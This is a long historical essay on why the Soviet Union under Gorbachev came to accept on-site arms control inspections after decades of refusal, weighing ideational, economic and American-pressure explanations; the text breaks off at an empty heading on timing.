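# Why the Soviet Union under Gorbachev accepted arms control inspections it had long refused

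## What Moscow had refused and what it accepted

Between 1986 and 1991 the Soviet Union accepted foreign inspection of its troops, its missile bases and some of its weapons plants, after refusing it for about forty years. Soviet diplomats had argued that inspectors would use a treaty as cover to spy on Soviet arms while no disarmament took place. Yet from July 1988 the Soviet Union housed up to thirty resident American inspectors outside a missile plant at Votkinsk, a town west of the Ural mountains. The change came under Mikhail Gorbachev, who led the Soviet Communist Party, and with it the country, from March 1985. Historians know fairly well what he accepted but disagree about why he did so when his predecessors had not.

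In an on-site inspection, foreign or international inspectors visit a place on a state's territory to check that the state is keeping an agreement. An intrusive inspection reaches places or information the state would otherwise keep secret, and a mandatory inspection is one the host has no right to refuse. Governments usually limit the burden with a quota, the maximum number of inspections a state must accept, or may demand, in a given period. At Votkinsk the Americans practised portal monitoring, the permanent inspection of everything large enough to matter that leaves a factory gate. Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the official American history completed in 1993, records that they could watch the gate and perimeter at all hours, for at least three years and at most thirteen. A Soviet team had the same right at a former rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah.

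The case has recently attracted interest from outside Cold War history. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker 2023) examines what the Soviet case could teach governments that want to check each other's compliance with rules on artificial intelligence.

### What satellites could check

When two states agree to give up weapons, each needs a way to check that the other has done so. This is called verification, and the two superpowers never gave it the same weight. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) compared their official positions. The American arms control agency called verification "the critical element of arms control", while a Soviet statement called for it only on the scale that was "truly necessary".

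From the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could partly verify arms limits from outside each other's territory by using national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, radars and sensors. These work well on missile flights and on large objects that stay in the open, such as missile silos. Every type of missile gives off its own pattern of heat and radio signals in a test, so a state can hardly develop a new one unseen. According to the Arms Control Association's *On-Site Inspections*, President Lyndon Johnson told the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev that the United States would place "maximum reliance" on these means, and this probably helped to bring Moscow into the strategic arms talks (SALT) in 1969. For the next ten years the negotiators were able to do without inspectors because they were limiting things that satellites could count.

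Satellites cannot see through a factory roof or into a closed canister, and the clearest example of this problem was the missile plant at Votkinsk. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the two countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, including the Soviet SS-20. But as The Moscow Times (2012) explained, the plant that had made the SS-20 also made the SS-25, a permitted intercontinental missile. Both were carried on trucks, and the SS-25 was slightly larger, so an SS-20 could in principle have left the plant inside an SS-25. American inspectors at the gate therefore X-rayed the canisters.

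Chemical weapons were a harder problem, because a plant that makes nerve agent can look the same as one that makes something harmless. In 1970, Soviet diplomats gave this as a reason international control could not work. Underground nuclear tests fell between the two in difficulty. Seismometers abroad picked them up, but the Americans wanted to visit the site when a tremor might have been either an earthquake or a small bomb.

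Inspectors could not be everywhere. The Los Angeles Times, in *Cheating on Arms Treaty Not Worth It, Experts Say*, quoted an American official as saying that the Soviet Union covered seven million square miles and that inspectors would never see 6.99 million of them. Inspection was useful at places that a satellite had already found or the other side had declared.

### Forty years of refusal

Secrecy was militarily useful to the Soviet Union while it was the weaker side. When President Dwight Eisenhower proposed in 1955 that each country let the other photograph it from the air, the United States had many more nuclear weapons, and Moscow answered that the photographs would help the Americans aim them. A first strike meant to disarm the Soviet Union would have required good maps. Secrecy also gave Moscow something to bargain with. Jacob Malik, the Soviet representative at the United Nations,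 said in 1948 that it would be folly to disclose everything and then watch the other side find a pretext to drop disarmament. Secrecy had also become a habit. Kokeyev and Androsov (1990), in *Verification*, describe a "cult of secrecy" that grew up in the years of Stalin's terror and hardened in the Second World War and the Cold War. Both men worked in the Soviet Foreign Ministry and were defending Gorbachev's policy, so they had reason to be harsh about earlier leaders. Their account of the military motive is easier to trust, because Malik had given much the same reasoning four decades earlier.

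Moscow's refusal began in 1946, when it turned down the Baruch Plan, an American scheme for international ownership of nuclear materials with unlimited inspection. Afterwards the Soviet position was that disarmament should come before inspection. Inspectors could watch a state destroy weapons but could not examine the weapons it kept. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered inspectors free access to everything, but only once all states had disarmed completely. He told the American envoy Averell Harriman that a man asking for inspection reminded him of a cat who promised to eat only the mice and leave the bacon alone. According to the Arms Control Association, he later regretted his stubbornness. In 1969 the Soviet Union and its allies drafted a ban on chemical weapons under which each government would monitor its own compliance. Moscow had not always opposed inspection. In 1928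 Soviet diplomats had proposed on-site inspection of states under well-founded suspicion of cheating, at a time when Washington's instructions to its own delegation ruled out any inspection by foreigners.

Before Gorbachev, the Soviet Union had offered or agreed to on-site inspections only in limited forms. In July 1960, during talks on a nuclear test ban, it offered a quota of three inspections a year on its territory. The Americans and British wanted twenty. By early 1963 they had lowered their demand to seven and the Soviet Union was offering two or three, but the talks stalled. That summer the three governments settled for a treaty that did not cover underground tests and required no inspectors. When they tried again for a full ban between 1977 and 1980, they agreed to voluntary inspections, in which a state could ask to inspect a suspicious event and the other could decline if it gave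 reasons.

The 1976 treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions (blasts set off for engineering purposes) went further on paper. It allowed the verifying side to send observers to the site of any group of explosions with a planned total above 150 kilotons, and a U.S. State Department document of the time describes their right to measure each blast as "unqualified". But the Arms Control Association's *Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty (PNET)* dates the treaty's entry into force to 11 December 1990, so the clause was not binding for the first fourteen years.

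The Soviet position on chemical weapons inspections shifted, but only narrowly. In 1982 the Soviet Union proposed regular inspections of the destruction of stockpiles, and voluntary inspections where a state suspected a violation. In February 1984 it said it could accept a "permanent presence" of international inspectors at the destruction sites. A report on the Geneva talks in the legal database vLex calls this a departure from earlier policy. A Soviet paper on the procedures followed on 2 April, according to the United Nations catalogue. The offer still fitted the old formula, since inspectors would see only weapons that were being destroyed. When the Americans asked that year for access to any facility without having to give a reason, the Soviet Union, in a reply preserved in the Marxists Internet Archive, rejected the idea as a way of uncovering military and commercial secrets.

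The Soviet Union also signed an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations body that checks that civil nuclear material is not used in bombs. As a recognised nuclear power it was not required to do so, and the agreement did not cover its weapons. When Gorbachev took office, none of these steps had let a foreign inspector into a working Soviet military site.

### The people

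The Politburo, the small committee at the head of the Communist Party, made the decisions. Gorbachev joined it as a farming specialist from the provinces and had almost no experience of nuclear questions before he became General Secretary. Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister since 1957, favoured arms talks but on terms of strict equality with the United States. In July 1985 Gorbachev replaced him with Eduard Shevardnadze, the party chief of Georgia, who had no background in diplomacy. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev led the General Staff, the central planning body of the Soviet armed forces, from 1984 to 1988. He resisted inspections but later helped persuade the officers to accept the new policy. The American president, Ronald Reagan, distrusted Soviet promises and wanted to get rid of nuclear weapons. His Secretary of State, George Shultz, ran most of the negotiation.

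### The acceptances, 1986 to 1991

A first sign of change came in a private letter from Gorbachev to Reagan on 5 December 1985, six weeks before the public record starts. Gorbachev wrote that if the United States joined a halt in nuclear testing, American inspectors could come to the Soviet Union to settle doubts about cheating. Time reported that the offer, though vague, persuaded Reagan to reconsider his refusal to discuss a test ban.

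- 15 January 1986: Gorbachev proposes to abolish nuclear weapons by 2000 and offers on-site inspection as part of the plan, for chemical weapons too.
- Summer 1986: American scientists set up seismic instruments near the Soviet nuclear test site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan.
- 22 September 1986: The Soviet Union and 34 other states agree at Stockholm to mandatory inspection of military activities in Europe.
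- 11–12 October 1986: At the Reykjavik summit, Gorbachev tells Reagan he will go as far on verification as American doubts require.
- April 1987: In a speech in Prague, Gorbachev extends the offer to missiles that remain in service, and to test ranges, factories and bases.
- September 1987: Members of the US Congress visit a disputed radar station near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia.
- October 1987: Delegates to the chemical weapons talks tour the military site at Shikhany, on the Volga.
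- 8 December 1987: Gorbachev and Reagan sign the INF Treaty.
- 1 July 1988: INF inspections begin, and with them the American right to keep a team at Votkinsk.
- 14 September 1988: American specialists measure a Soviet nuclear explosion at Semipalatinsk.
- June 1990: The two governments agree to destroy most of their chemical weapons, with inspectors present.
- 19 November 1990: NATO and Warsaw Pact states sign a treaty on conventional forces in Europe, with inspections to check the cuts.
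- 11 December 1990: The 1974 and 1976 treaties on underground explosions enter into force, with new rights to measure on the spot.
- May 1991: Soviet crews destroy the last of 654 SS-20 missiles at Kapustin Yar, in front of an American team.
- 31 July 1991: The two countries sign START, the first treaty to cut their long-range nuclear forces, with twelve kinds of inspection.

These events differ a good deal in importance. A speech commits a government to little, and on an invited tour the host chooses what the visitor sees. The Stockholm agreement was the first to take away the host's right to refuse. *Europe Security Pact Approved*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported it as the first Soviet acceptance of automatic inspection of conventional forces deep inside the country. The agreement dealt only with confidence-building measures, which are rules that make military activity more visible and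 predictable without reducing forces. That made it an easy place to start, though *Accord at Stockholm*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, already described it as a precedent for the nuclear and chemical talks. The sequence supports this view, since Moscow accepted inspection of exercises first, then of medium-range missiles, and then of the intercontinental missiles on which Soviet deterrence rested. Baker finds the same pattern across nuclear arms control, where every strong inspection system grew out of a weaker one.

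Moscow did not simply give way to American demands. In 1987 Washington demanded "anywhere, anytime" inspections, meaning short-notice access to any suspect site, whether or not the treaty listed it, but then withdrew the demand. According to the Arms Control Association, Soviet negotiators were soon proposing inspections that the United States could not accept.

### Five explanations

The first explanation is "new thinking," Gorbachev's doctrine that security had to be mutual and achieved mainly by political means. A leader who believes his country is safer when its rival feels safe has a reason to accept the rival's inspections.

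One explanation is economic weakness. On this view, the Soviet economy could not sustain another round of the arms race, and Moscow had to accept inspections to get the treaties that would end it.

Others emphasize changes in personnel, arguing that Gorbachev removed or bypassed the officials who had guarded secrecy and used his powers as General Secretary to overrule the rest.

According to the learning explanation, Soviet leaders and experts drew lessons from experience, including decades of failed talks, the Chernobyl reactor accident of April 1986, and long conversations with Western scientists and statesmen.

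Finally, secrecy had become less valuable to the Soviet Union. American satellites could already detect much of what it was hiding, and now that it had as many nuclear weapons as the United States, it had less to fear from revealing its forces.

The five explanations are compatible. In 1987 Gorbachev believed in mutual security, worried about the budget and dismissed a few marshals. The dispute is over which of the five was necessary, meaning that Moscow would have kept refusing without it. Vladislav Zubok, a historian writing in Boston Review, thinks that Gorbachev's programme of reform and the idealism that went with it mattered far more than money. He dates the serious budget trouble only to the end of 1988, when the American team already had the right to be at Votkinsk. Anyone who argues that economic pressure was necessary has to show that the leadership felt the strain well before it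 appeared in the accounts.

The falling value of secrecy also does not easily explain when Moscow accepted inspections. Kokeyev and Androsov argue that Soviet caution about inspectors made sense while the United States was stronger and became "an anachronism" once the two sides reached nuclear parity, around the start of the 1970s. If they are right, Moscow kept refusing for some fifteen years after the military reason for doing so had disappeared.

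## New thinking: the explanation from ideas

One answer to that puzzle is that Soviet leaders' beliefs changed later than the military balance did. In the 1970s they had about as many nuclear weapons as the Americans but still assumed that anything that reassured the United States must weaken the Soviet Union. Gorbachev came to believe that reassuring the United States could make the Soviet Union safer, which gave him a reason to let inspectors in.

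### Why a state might want inspectors

If a state hides its forces, its rival cannot tell whether they are guarding a border or preparing to cross it, so the rival plans for the worst and arms further. The secretive state has then helped create a stronger and more nervous opponent. Inspectors who find no preparations for an attack can reverse this. Their visit benefits the inspected state even if it never sends inspectors abroad, because its rival has less reason to arm or to strike first in a crisis.

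The case for accepting inspections depends on what the rival does with the information it gains. Earlier Soviet governments had assumed that the Americans would use it against them. Those who accepted the new thinking expected it mostly to reassure the Americans.

In November 1983, NATO rehearsed its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. *Explaining the End of the Cold War* (Suri 2002) cites Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London, who recalled that the KGB thought the countdown to nuclear war might have begun. Soviet commanders put aircraft in East Germany on heightened alert. Most memoirists and historians accept that the danger was real, though the former British foreign minister Geoffrey Howe played it down. Soviet observers at the exercise could have made NATO safer by reporting that it was a drill.

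### Where the ideas came from

The idea that rivals can only be secure together was known as "common security" before Gorbachev took it up. In April 1982 an international commission under Olof Palme, the leader of the Swedish Social Democrats, adopted a report on the idea, which came out later that year. SIPRI's *Policies for Common Security* (1985) explains that no country can make itself secure in the long run by decisions about its own forces alone, because its security also depends on how its adversaries act and react. The French text of the Palme report, *Sécurité collective*, lists among the commission's members Cyrus Vance, a former American Secretary of State, and Georgi Arbatov, who ran the Moscow institute that studied the United States and later became one of Gorbachev's advisers.

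The new thinking also had Soviet origins. English (2000), in *Russia and the Idea of the West*, argues that Gorbachev's foreign policy resulted from an intellectual revolution among liberal academics and policy advisers. He traces it to February 1956, when Khrushchev denounced Stalin and made it a little safer to speak openly. Over the following years the leadership set up research centres and journals to help it compete with the West, and gave their staff foreign literature that ordinary citizens could not get. Some of the staff came to doubt that the Soviet Union should be competing with the West at all. On English's account, by the early 1980s they and Gorbachev were waiting for a chance to change foreign policy.

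A few Soviet analysts and officials argued for these ideas openly before Gorbachev took power. Zubok, in Boston Review, describes analysts in Moscow who were writing about "new thinking" for the nuclear age in 1982 and 1983, and Georgi Shakhnazarov, a senior Central Committee official who defended the idea of indivisible security in print.

Soviet military planners had reached part of the same conclusion through their own studies. Their war plans assumed that troops would advance 150 kilometres a day across Europe. According to Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, General Staff studies of 1968 and 1972 found that troops on a nuclear battlefield could not advance even 50 kilometres a day, and that most would die of radiation. The planners kept these findings to themselves because Party doctrine required every scenario to end in victory.

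Gorbachev made several of these ideas official on 25 February 1986, in his report to the 27th Party Congress. He said that modern weapons meant no state could hope to defend itself by military means alone, and that security between the Soviet Union and the United States could only be mutual. He thought it unwise for either side to protect itself at the other's expense, because frightened governments behave unpredictably. According to Tribune's *Summary of the political report of the CPSU Central Committee* (1986), he also said that global problems "cannot be resolved by one state or group of states".

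The same report called for strictly verified cuts in all countries' forces to a level of "reasonable sufficiency", meaning that each state would keep the forces it needs for defence without trying to match its rival weapon for weapon. This makes inspection easier to accept, because a shortfall discovered by inspectors, which would be a weakness under strict parity, matters little as long as the state can still defend itself.

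At the Congress, Gorbachev hedged the principle heavily, saying that the limit would depend on what the United States and its allies did and that the Soviet Union would not accept less security than they had. He later loosened these conditions. Before the Reykjavik summit he stopped asking the Americans to count British and French nuclear weapons in the balance, and in December 1988 he announced a cut of 500,000 troops without asking for anything in return. Many officers hated this approach. Zubok writes that when Akhromeyev presented a doctrine along these lines at the General Staff's academy, he met with shock and muffled "cries of treason".

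### The argument in premises

Put as an argument, the explanation has three premises:

1. The ideas were circulating in Moscow before Gorbachev took power in March 1985.
2. Gorbachev believed them.
3. They gave him a reason to be more open than Soviet material interests required.

If all three are true, a leader without these beliefs would probably have kept the inspectors out, or let in fewer of them.

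There is good evidence that these ideas were known in Moscow for years before 1985, but they apparently did not change policy. Arbatov sat on the Palme Commission in 1982, yet in 1984 Soviet negotiators still rejected the American request for open access to suspected chemical weapons sites. Gorbachev's predecessors repeatedly declared that nobody could win a nuclear war but kept building missiles.

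The reformers also had no programme ready. Holloway (2007), in *Moving to Globalization*, points out that people in many countries already thought security had to be mutual, and that the Moscow institutes gave Gorbachev no clear set of ideas when he took office. He was commenting on an essay by Anatoly Chernyaev, Gorbachev's foreign policy assistant, who gave the institutes even less weight. Holloway thinks they mattered mainly as a pool of specialists Gorbachev could draw on. Common security is also only a general reason to reassure a rival, and does not by itself explain why Gorbachev accepted American inspectors at the gate of a missile plant.

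### Did Gorbachev believe it?

Gorbachev probably did not have these ideas in 1985, or not in any worked-out form. Holloway thinks he developed them while trying to get the country out of its difficulties. Even his report to the 27th Party Congress was cautious about inspection. He told the delegates that the Soviet Union was open to verification but that verification without disarmament made no sense, which was close to the old Soviet position. American analysts noticed the caution. In April, the CIA's *The 27th CPSU Congress* (1986) concluded that the meeting was "not the decisive break with the past" that some had predicted.

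Seven months after the Congress, Moscow agreed at Stockholm to inspections of military exercises, under an accord that cut no forces. By the formula Gorbachev had used in February, inspections without disarmament made no sense. They do make sense if it is worthwhile in itself to reassure neighbours, who are frightened by such exercises. The Stockholm agreement is therefore better evidence for the explanation from ideas than the speech, although a government might also sign such an agreement because it required few concessions and improved relations.

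The private evidence of Gorbachev's motives is mixed. In a closed speech to senior diplomats in May 1986, he called peace "the value above anything" and said that neither a world war nor the arms race could be won. This matches what he said in public, although the text comes from a collection that he published in 1993. Chernyaev wrote in his diary on 18 January 1986, after the announcement of the plan to abolish nuclear weapons, that Gorbachev seemed to have decided to end the arms race at all costs, because "no one will attack us even if we disarm totally". Chernyaev wrote this at the time and not for the public, but it is an aide's interpretation of Gorbachev's thinking. In the next sentence, Chernyaev explains that the country could not revive until it was free of the burden of the arms race.

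Before Reykjavik, Gorbachev seemed to make that economic argument himself when he warned his colleagues that the Soviet Union would lose a new round of the arms race "because we are at the limit of our capabilities".

Archie Brown, a British political scientist, reads such remarks differently. The worry at the time was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's plan for a missile shield in space. Brown, whom Zubok quotes, holds that by then Gorbachev saw SDI less as a threat than as "a further argument" for a change he already wanted. Savranskaya and Blanton also cite Brown's book *The Gorbachev Factor* (1996) on the power of appointments and the power of ideas. In their account, the two powers worked together because Gorbachev promoted people whose ideas he wanted in policy.

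Brown's reading is plausible, since a leader trying to persuade a committee will pick arguments its members already accept. But if Gorbachev talked about money because the Politburo worried about it, he may also have talked about peace to audiences that wanted to hear about it.

### Could weakness have done the same work?

The main objection to this explanation is that Gorbachev had to retreat anyway, and new thinking gave him a dignified way to describe the retreat. The American political scientists Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) complained that scholars had produced dozens of complex models of the influence of ideas but only a few simple accounts of economic incentives.

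Two years later, English (2002) replied in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End*, accusing them of favouring material causes and leaving out the new thinkers. According to Evangelista (2014), in *Explaining the Cold War's end*, English and his allies accept that the economy was in trouble but regard economic and military conditions as "indeterminate", meaning that these conditions did not dictate the Soviet response.

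Events in the years just before Gorbachev support this. Economic growth was already slow in 1983, and the war in Afghanistan was going badly. Yuri Andropov, then General Secretary, admitted that the army had failed to destroy the guerrillas but rejected withdrawal. When Reagan increased the pressure, the Soviets walked out of the Geneva arms talks. Anatoly Dobrynin, the long-serving Soviet ambassador in Washington, thought Reagan's belligerence had produced the opposite of its intended effect.

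A harder line might not have been ruinously expensive either. From 1983 Soviet designers studied ways to defeat a missile shield without copying it. Zubok reports that they began with two hundred options, cut the list to thirty, and estimated the cost at a tenth of the American programme's. Designers who want funding tend to make low estimates, so the true figure was probably higher.

Shakhnazarov later thought the country might have reformed along Chinese lines, with the arms race continuing, if the Politburo had chosen Viktor Grishin or Grigory Romanov, two members of the old guard, in March 1985. He had worked for Gorbachev and had some reason to make him look indispensable. Holloway, who had no such reason, agrees that other courses were open.

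Moscow's acceptance of inspection strengthens this reply. Economic weakness is a good reason to cut an army, but it also gives a state a motive to hide how weak it is, and the Soviet Union reasoned this way in the 1950s. If decline alone had driven policy, one might have expected more secrecy. An economic determinist can answer that Moscow was short of warheads in 1955 and had to conceal it, while in 1986 it had plenty of warheads but was short of money. That is a fair answer, and it preserves the economic explanation of why Moscow wanted treaties. It does less to explain why Moscow accepted inspection at Stockholm, where the agreement saved it hardly any money.

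The two camps are closer than their exchanges suggest. In *From Old Thinking to New Thinking in Qualitative Research*, Brooks and Wohlforth addressed English's challenge about hard-line alternatives and said he had misunderstood their research design. But Wohlforth himself calls the contrast between ideology and power "too rough" in *Ideology and the Cold War*. Holloway also thinks the American debate is needlessly polarised, since Gorbachev formed his ideas in response to the country's problems and those ideas then guided how he dealt with them. Even so, English's point about the alternatives holds, because weakness narrowed Moscow's options but left several that involved no inspectors.

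### Telling belief from rhetoric

If Gorbachev had used the language of mutual security only for public effect, we would expect him to have spoken differently in private. The best evidence on this comes from a related subject, the use of force in Eastern Europe. Evangelista notes that Gorbachev told the Politburo in July 1986 that the methods used in Hungary and Czechoslovakia, meaning invasion, "will not work". That November he warned the East European leaders that they could no longer count on Soviet troops. He did not announce the principle publicly until December 1988. By then he had acted on it in private for two years, which suggests that he believed in it, although "will not work" is a practical judgement as much as a moral one.

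Soviet diplomats held to the principle a year later, when they had an easy excuse to drop it. On 24 December 1989, during the Romanian revolution, the American ambassador hinted that Washington might not object to Soviet military help for the rebels. The deputy foreign minister, Ivan Aboimov, answered that Moscow could not imagine it "even theoretically". Thomas Blanton published the Soviet record in the bulletin of the Cold War International History Project, but the Russian Foreign Ministry had chosen which documents to release, and they show Soviet diplomats in a good light. The Soviet Union was also short of money and had practical reasons to stay out of Romania.

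Another sign of belief in the new thinking would be openness that earned Moscow nothing in negotiations. Evangelista argues that ideas reached Soviet leaders partly through a disarmament movement that crossed borders, and Zubok quotes him crediting that movement with the Soviet halt in nuclear testing, especially its length. The halt lasted from July 1985 to February 1987, though the United States refused to join. During it, Moscow let American scientists place instruments near the Semipalatinsk test site, again without any concession from Washington.

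Such cases are hard to interpret because Gorbachev was also courting Western opinion. After Reykjavik he stressed to the Politburo how large a propaganda victory the summit had been. Letting the scientists in would have made sense whether he believed in common security and wanted the Western public to feel safe, or only wanted that public to press its governments for concessions. A leader who only wanted concessions would have found it harder to justify nineteen months of restraint that won nothing from Washington.

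Evangelista recommends tracing such decisions through the archives and asking at each step what the leaders would have done if the economy had been healthy. For inspections, the papers of the officers who argued against them would be the most useful, but Savranskaya and Blanton report that the General Staff's archives are still closed.

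## Economic pressure: the explanation from weakness

The Soviet economy was weak in the 1980s, so nobody can observe what Soviet leaders would have done with a healthy one. In *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) argue that decline had made retrenchment, or cutting military and foreign commitments to what the state could afford, the reasonable choice even for officials who disliked it. Their subject is Soviet foreign policy as a whole, so anyone who uses their argument to explain inspections must also show why wanting economic relief led Soviet leaders to accept American inspectors.

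### How weak the economy was

Soviet growth had been slowing since about 1960. The CIA, in *Gorbachev and the Military* (1987), put it at 4.0 per cent a year in 1966–75, 2.3 per cent in 1976–80 and 2.2 per cent in 1981–84. Many economists thought these estimates too high, and the Russian economist G. I. Khanin produced lower ones, though his method is also disputed. Depending on which figures one projected forward, the Soviet Union in 1985 faced either years of slow growth or a decline. Its leaders leaned towards the more pessimistic view. Vadim Medvedev, who later sat on Gorbachev's Politburo, recalled that they assumed industrial growth had stopped by the early 1980s and real incomes had fallen.

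The United States had grown about one percentage point a year faster than the Soviet Union over the previous decade. Brooks and Wohlforth point out that Britain rethought its whole foreign policy before 1914, when it lagged Germany by only 0.8 points a year. The Soviet Union was also starting from further behind. Even on the CIA's figures, its output peaked at 57 per cent of the American level, in 1970.

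Most estimates of Soviet defence spending in the early 1980s fall between 15 and 20 per cent of output, at least four times the American share. The CIA's figure for 1980 was 15 per cent. The researcher Clifford Gaddy estimated 20 per cent from the share of the workforce in the defence sector, and Gorbachev gave the same figure. Oleg Baklanov, the Central Committee secretary for the defence industry, claimed less than 12 per cent but later acknowledged that it might have been 15.

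It is less certain that the burden was growing. Brooks and Wohlforth cite later CIA data in which it rose in the early and mid-1980s. In 1987, however, the agency reported that spending on military hardware had grown by only 1 to 2 per cent a year since about 1976. It estimated that defence would have absorbed nearly 20 per cent of output if the earlier pace had continued.

The price of oil, one of the country's main exports, fell by more than half in 1986. On 30 October Gorbachev told the Politburo that lower fuel prices had cost 13 billion roubles. He said the hard-currency deficit was running at 5–6 billion a year and imports had fallen from 24 billion to 13 billion in two years. The figures come from Chernyaev, Medvedev and Shakhnazarov (2007), *В Политбюро ЦК КПСС* ("In the Politburo"), a collection of notes the three men took at the time.

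The notes assign the 13 billion loss to 1985, before most of the price fall, so Gorbachev or the note-taker may have confused the years. But Brooks and Wohlforth's table shows a small hard-currency surplus for 1986, perhaps because import cuts had closed the gap. Soviet policy also caused some of the trouble. Yegor Ligachev, the party's second-ranking official, said on 27 October that the campaign against drinking had cost the state about 12 billion roubles in lost alcohol sales.

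Brooks and Wohlforth add another pressure, isolation from global production, which they think earlier writers had largely ignored. From the late 1970s Western and Japanese firms began to share the cost of research and to spread their factories across countries. By one count, new alliances between firms in information technology and biotechnology rose from 6.5 a year in 1970–75 to 271 a year in 1984–87. Soviet industry took no part in these changes. In 1987 it produced 51,000 personal computers, compared with nearly 8.7 million in the United States.

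The traditional Russian response to falling behind was to squeeze consumers and spend heavily on military research. That had worked for missiles and thermonuclear weapons in the 1950s, when the economy was growing fast, but it was much less likely to work against the combined research of the whole industrial world. Western governments also restricted the sale of advanced technology to Moscow, and Soviet officials understood that only a milder foreign policy would persuade those governments to ease the restrictions.

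### From weakness to inspectors

A weak state may prefer to hide its weakness, so this explanation must show why Moscow accepted inspections. Wohlforth starts from realism, the theory that states respond mainly to relative power. Realism predicts that a declining Soviet Union would do best to appease the stronger superpower.

According to this explanation, Moscow could free resources for the civilian economy only by spending less on weapons. Cutting alone was risky because the Americans might press on with new missiles and a space-based defense against Soviet ones, so Moscow wanted treaties that bound both sides. Reagan would not sign such treaties on trust, and the US Constitution required two thirds of the Senate to approve them. The treaties on underground explosions, for example, took effect only after the two sides had added new rights to measure the explosions. Moscow therefore had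 to accept inspection to get the treaties that would let it spend less.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from Marshal Akhromeyev. In December 1987, at the summit where Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, he told Shultz that his country was in trouble and "that is why we made such a lopsided deal on INF". Shultz reported the remark in his memoirs, and Akhromeyev may have been trying to win American goodwill. But he made much the same point to Russian readers in a book with the diplomat Georgy Kornienko. They wrote that everyone who knew the real state of the economy in the mid-1980s understood that the country could no longer afford military confrontation with the United States and NATO.

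Officials like Akhromeyev matter to Brooks and Wohlforth's argument because they had not accepted new thinking. If the new ideas had been decisive, these officials should have fought the policy, but few did so effectively. Dmitry Yazov, who became defence minister in 1987 and joined the coup against Gorbachev in 1991, later said that Moscow had lacked the power to oppose the NATO countries and had to "negotiate, and reduce, reduce, reduce". Igor Belousov, who ran the Military-Industrial Commission from 1988, told the committee coordinating arms policy that the country needed START "like we need bread and water".

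Yazov was speaking a decade after the event, and Belousov after the budget had collapsed. Agreeing to cut weapons is also different from agreeing to let foreigners check the cuts. In 1987 the CIA had reports that verification measures were among the proposals causing tension between Gorbachev and his officers. The old guard's acceptance of retrenchment is therefore weaker evidence about inspection than about the size of the army.

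### What Gorbachev told his colleagues

On 4 October 1986, a week before Reykjavik, Gorbachev warned that the country would lose another round of the arms race. Brooks and Wohlforth place the warning at a Politburo session, but the Gorbachev Foundation's *Октябрь 1986 года* ("October 1986") and the index published by the National Security Archive (2006) both list a meeting with the small group preparing for the summit, which included Akhromeyev and the head of the KGB. In the fullest version, from Chernyaev's notes, Gorbachev added that Japan and West Germany might soon join their strength to America's, and that the pressure on the Soviet economy would then be "unbelievable".

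Gorbachev made the same case to the full Politburo on 8 October. According to Chernyaev and colleagues, he said Washington wanted the talks to make no progress while the arms race overloaded the Soviet economy. A nuclear submarine had just sunk in the Atlantic, and he said everyone had now seen what condition the country was in. Ligachev thought neither power could sustain the race. Gromyko, a member of the old guard who was by then head of state, called it a gross error to have deployed the SS-20, the missile Moscow was about to trade away.

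These notes are not verbatim, and Gorbachev's allies published them, but the official record of the next session, on 14 October, supports them. In the National Security Archive's *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (1986), Gorbachev says that agreement at Reykjavik would have made it easier to speed up the country's development, "and this is the main thing". In the same speech he called it an American illusion that the United States could exhaust the Soviet Union through an arms race, and he told his colleagues not to touch the defence budget.

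The two statements fit together if Gorbachev feared the next round of the arms race more than the existing burden. The five-year plan for 1986–90 raised military spending, and on 30 October he told the Politburo that the plan had to provide both guns and butter. Shevardnadze was more worried about the present, and on 27 October he asked whether the country could carry such an enormous defence burden in a field where "we usually don't count the money". So at least part of the leadership felt the strain two years before the end of 1988, when Zubok thinks the serious budget trouble began.

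Neither the published notes of 8 October nor the record of 14 October mentions inspection, either as a concession or as a bargaining chip. Short minutes leave out a great deal, but if the Politburo had seen inspection as a painful concession made for economic relief, one might expect somebody to have complained about it.

### Did Reagan's pressure win the concession?

Some Western writers credit American policy. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *American Grand Strategy* (2015) describes a long competition, sustained by the West's stronger economies, that "bankrupted Moscow in the end". In a more specific version, Reagan's military build-up and SDI "drove the Soviets to bankruptcy and despair". That phrase comes from an essay published by the Cold War International History Project, where it describes one of several rival accounts of how the Cold War ended.

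A good deal of evidence supports this explanation. In October 1986 Gorbachev told the group preparing for the Reykjavik summit that the American Pershing II missiles in West Germany were a pistol at the country's temple. Holloway's *The Soviet Preparation for Reykjavik* published the working papers for the summit, in which Soviet experts admitted to being four or five years behind the United States in research on space-based defences and blamed poorer optics, computers and other components. By 30 October Gorbachev was ready to let the Americans test parts of SDI in the air and at test sites on the ground, though not in space. Gromyko thought this was a serious concession.

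Dobrynin thought American belligerence had backfired. He had reason to resent Reagan after years of working for better relations, but some evidence supports him. According to the CIA, Soviet commanders used rising Western budgets to argue for larger ones of their own. Nikolai Ogarkov, Akhromeyev's predecessor at the General Staff, lost his post in 1984 for pressing this argument too hard. After Reykjavik, where Reagan had refused to limit SDI, Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for the defence industry, called for the industry's work to move to a new level. American pressure therefore gave Gorbachev a reason to seek a deal, but it also gave his opponents a reason to resist one.

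SDI also frightened Soviet experts less than the popular story suggests. According to the papers that Holloway published, the two countries were about level on ground-based missile defence, and full deployment in space would not come before 2010. Gorbachev also knew of the cheap countermeasures that his designers had studied. The biggest problem for the claim is that the INF Treaty placed no limits on SDI. If Gorbachev accepted inspectors to stop SDI, he did not get what he wanted. Reagan's admirers can answer that this shows how weak Gorbachev was, but he may have decided that SDI was not worth holding up a treaty for.

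### The problem of timing

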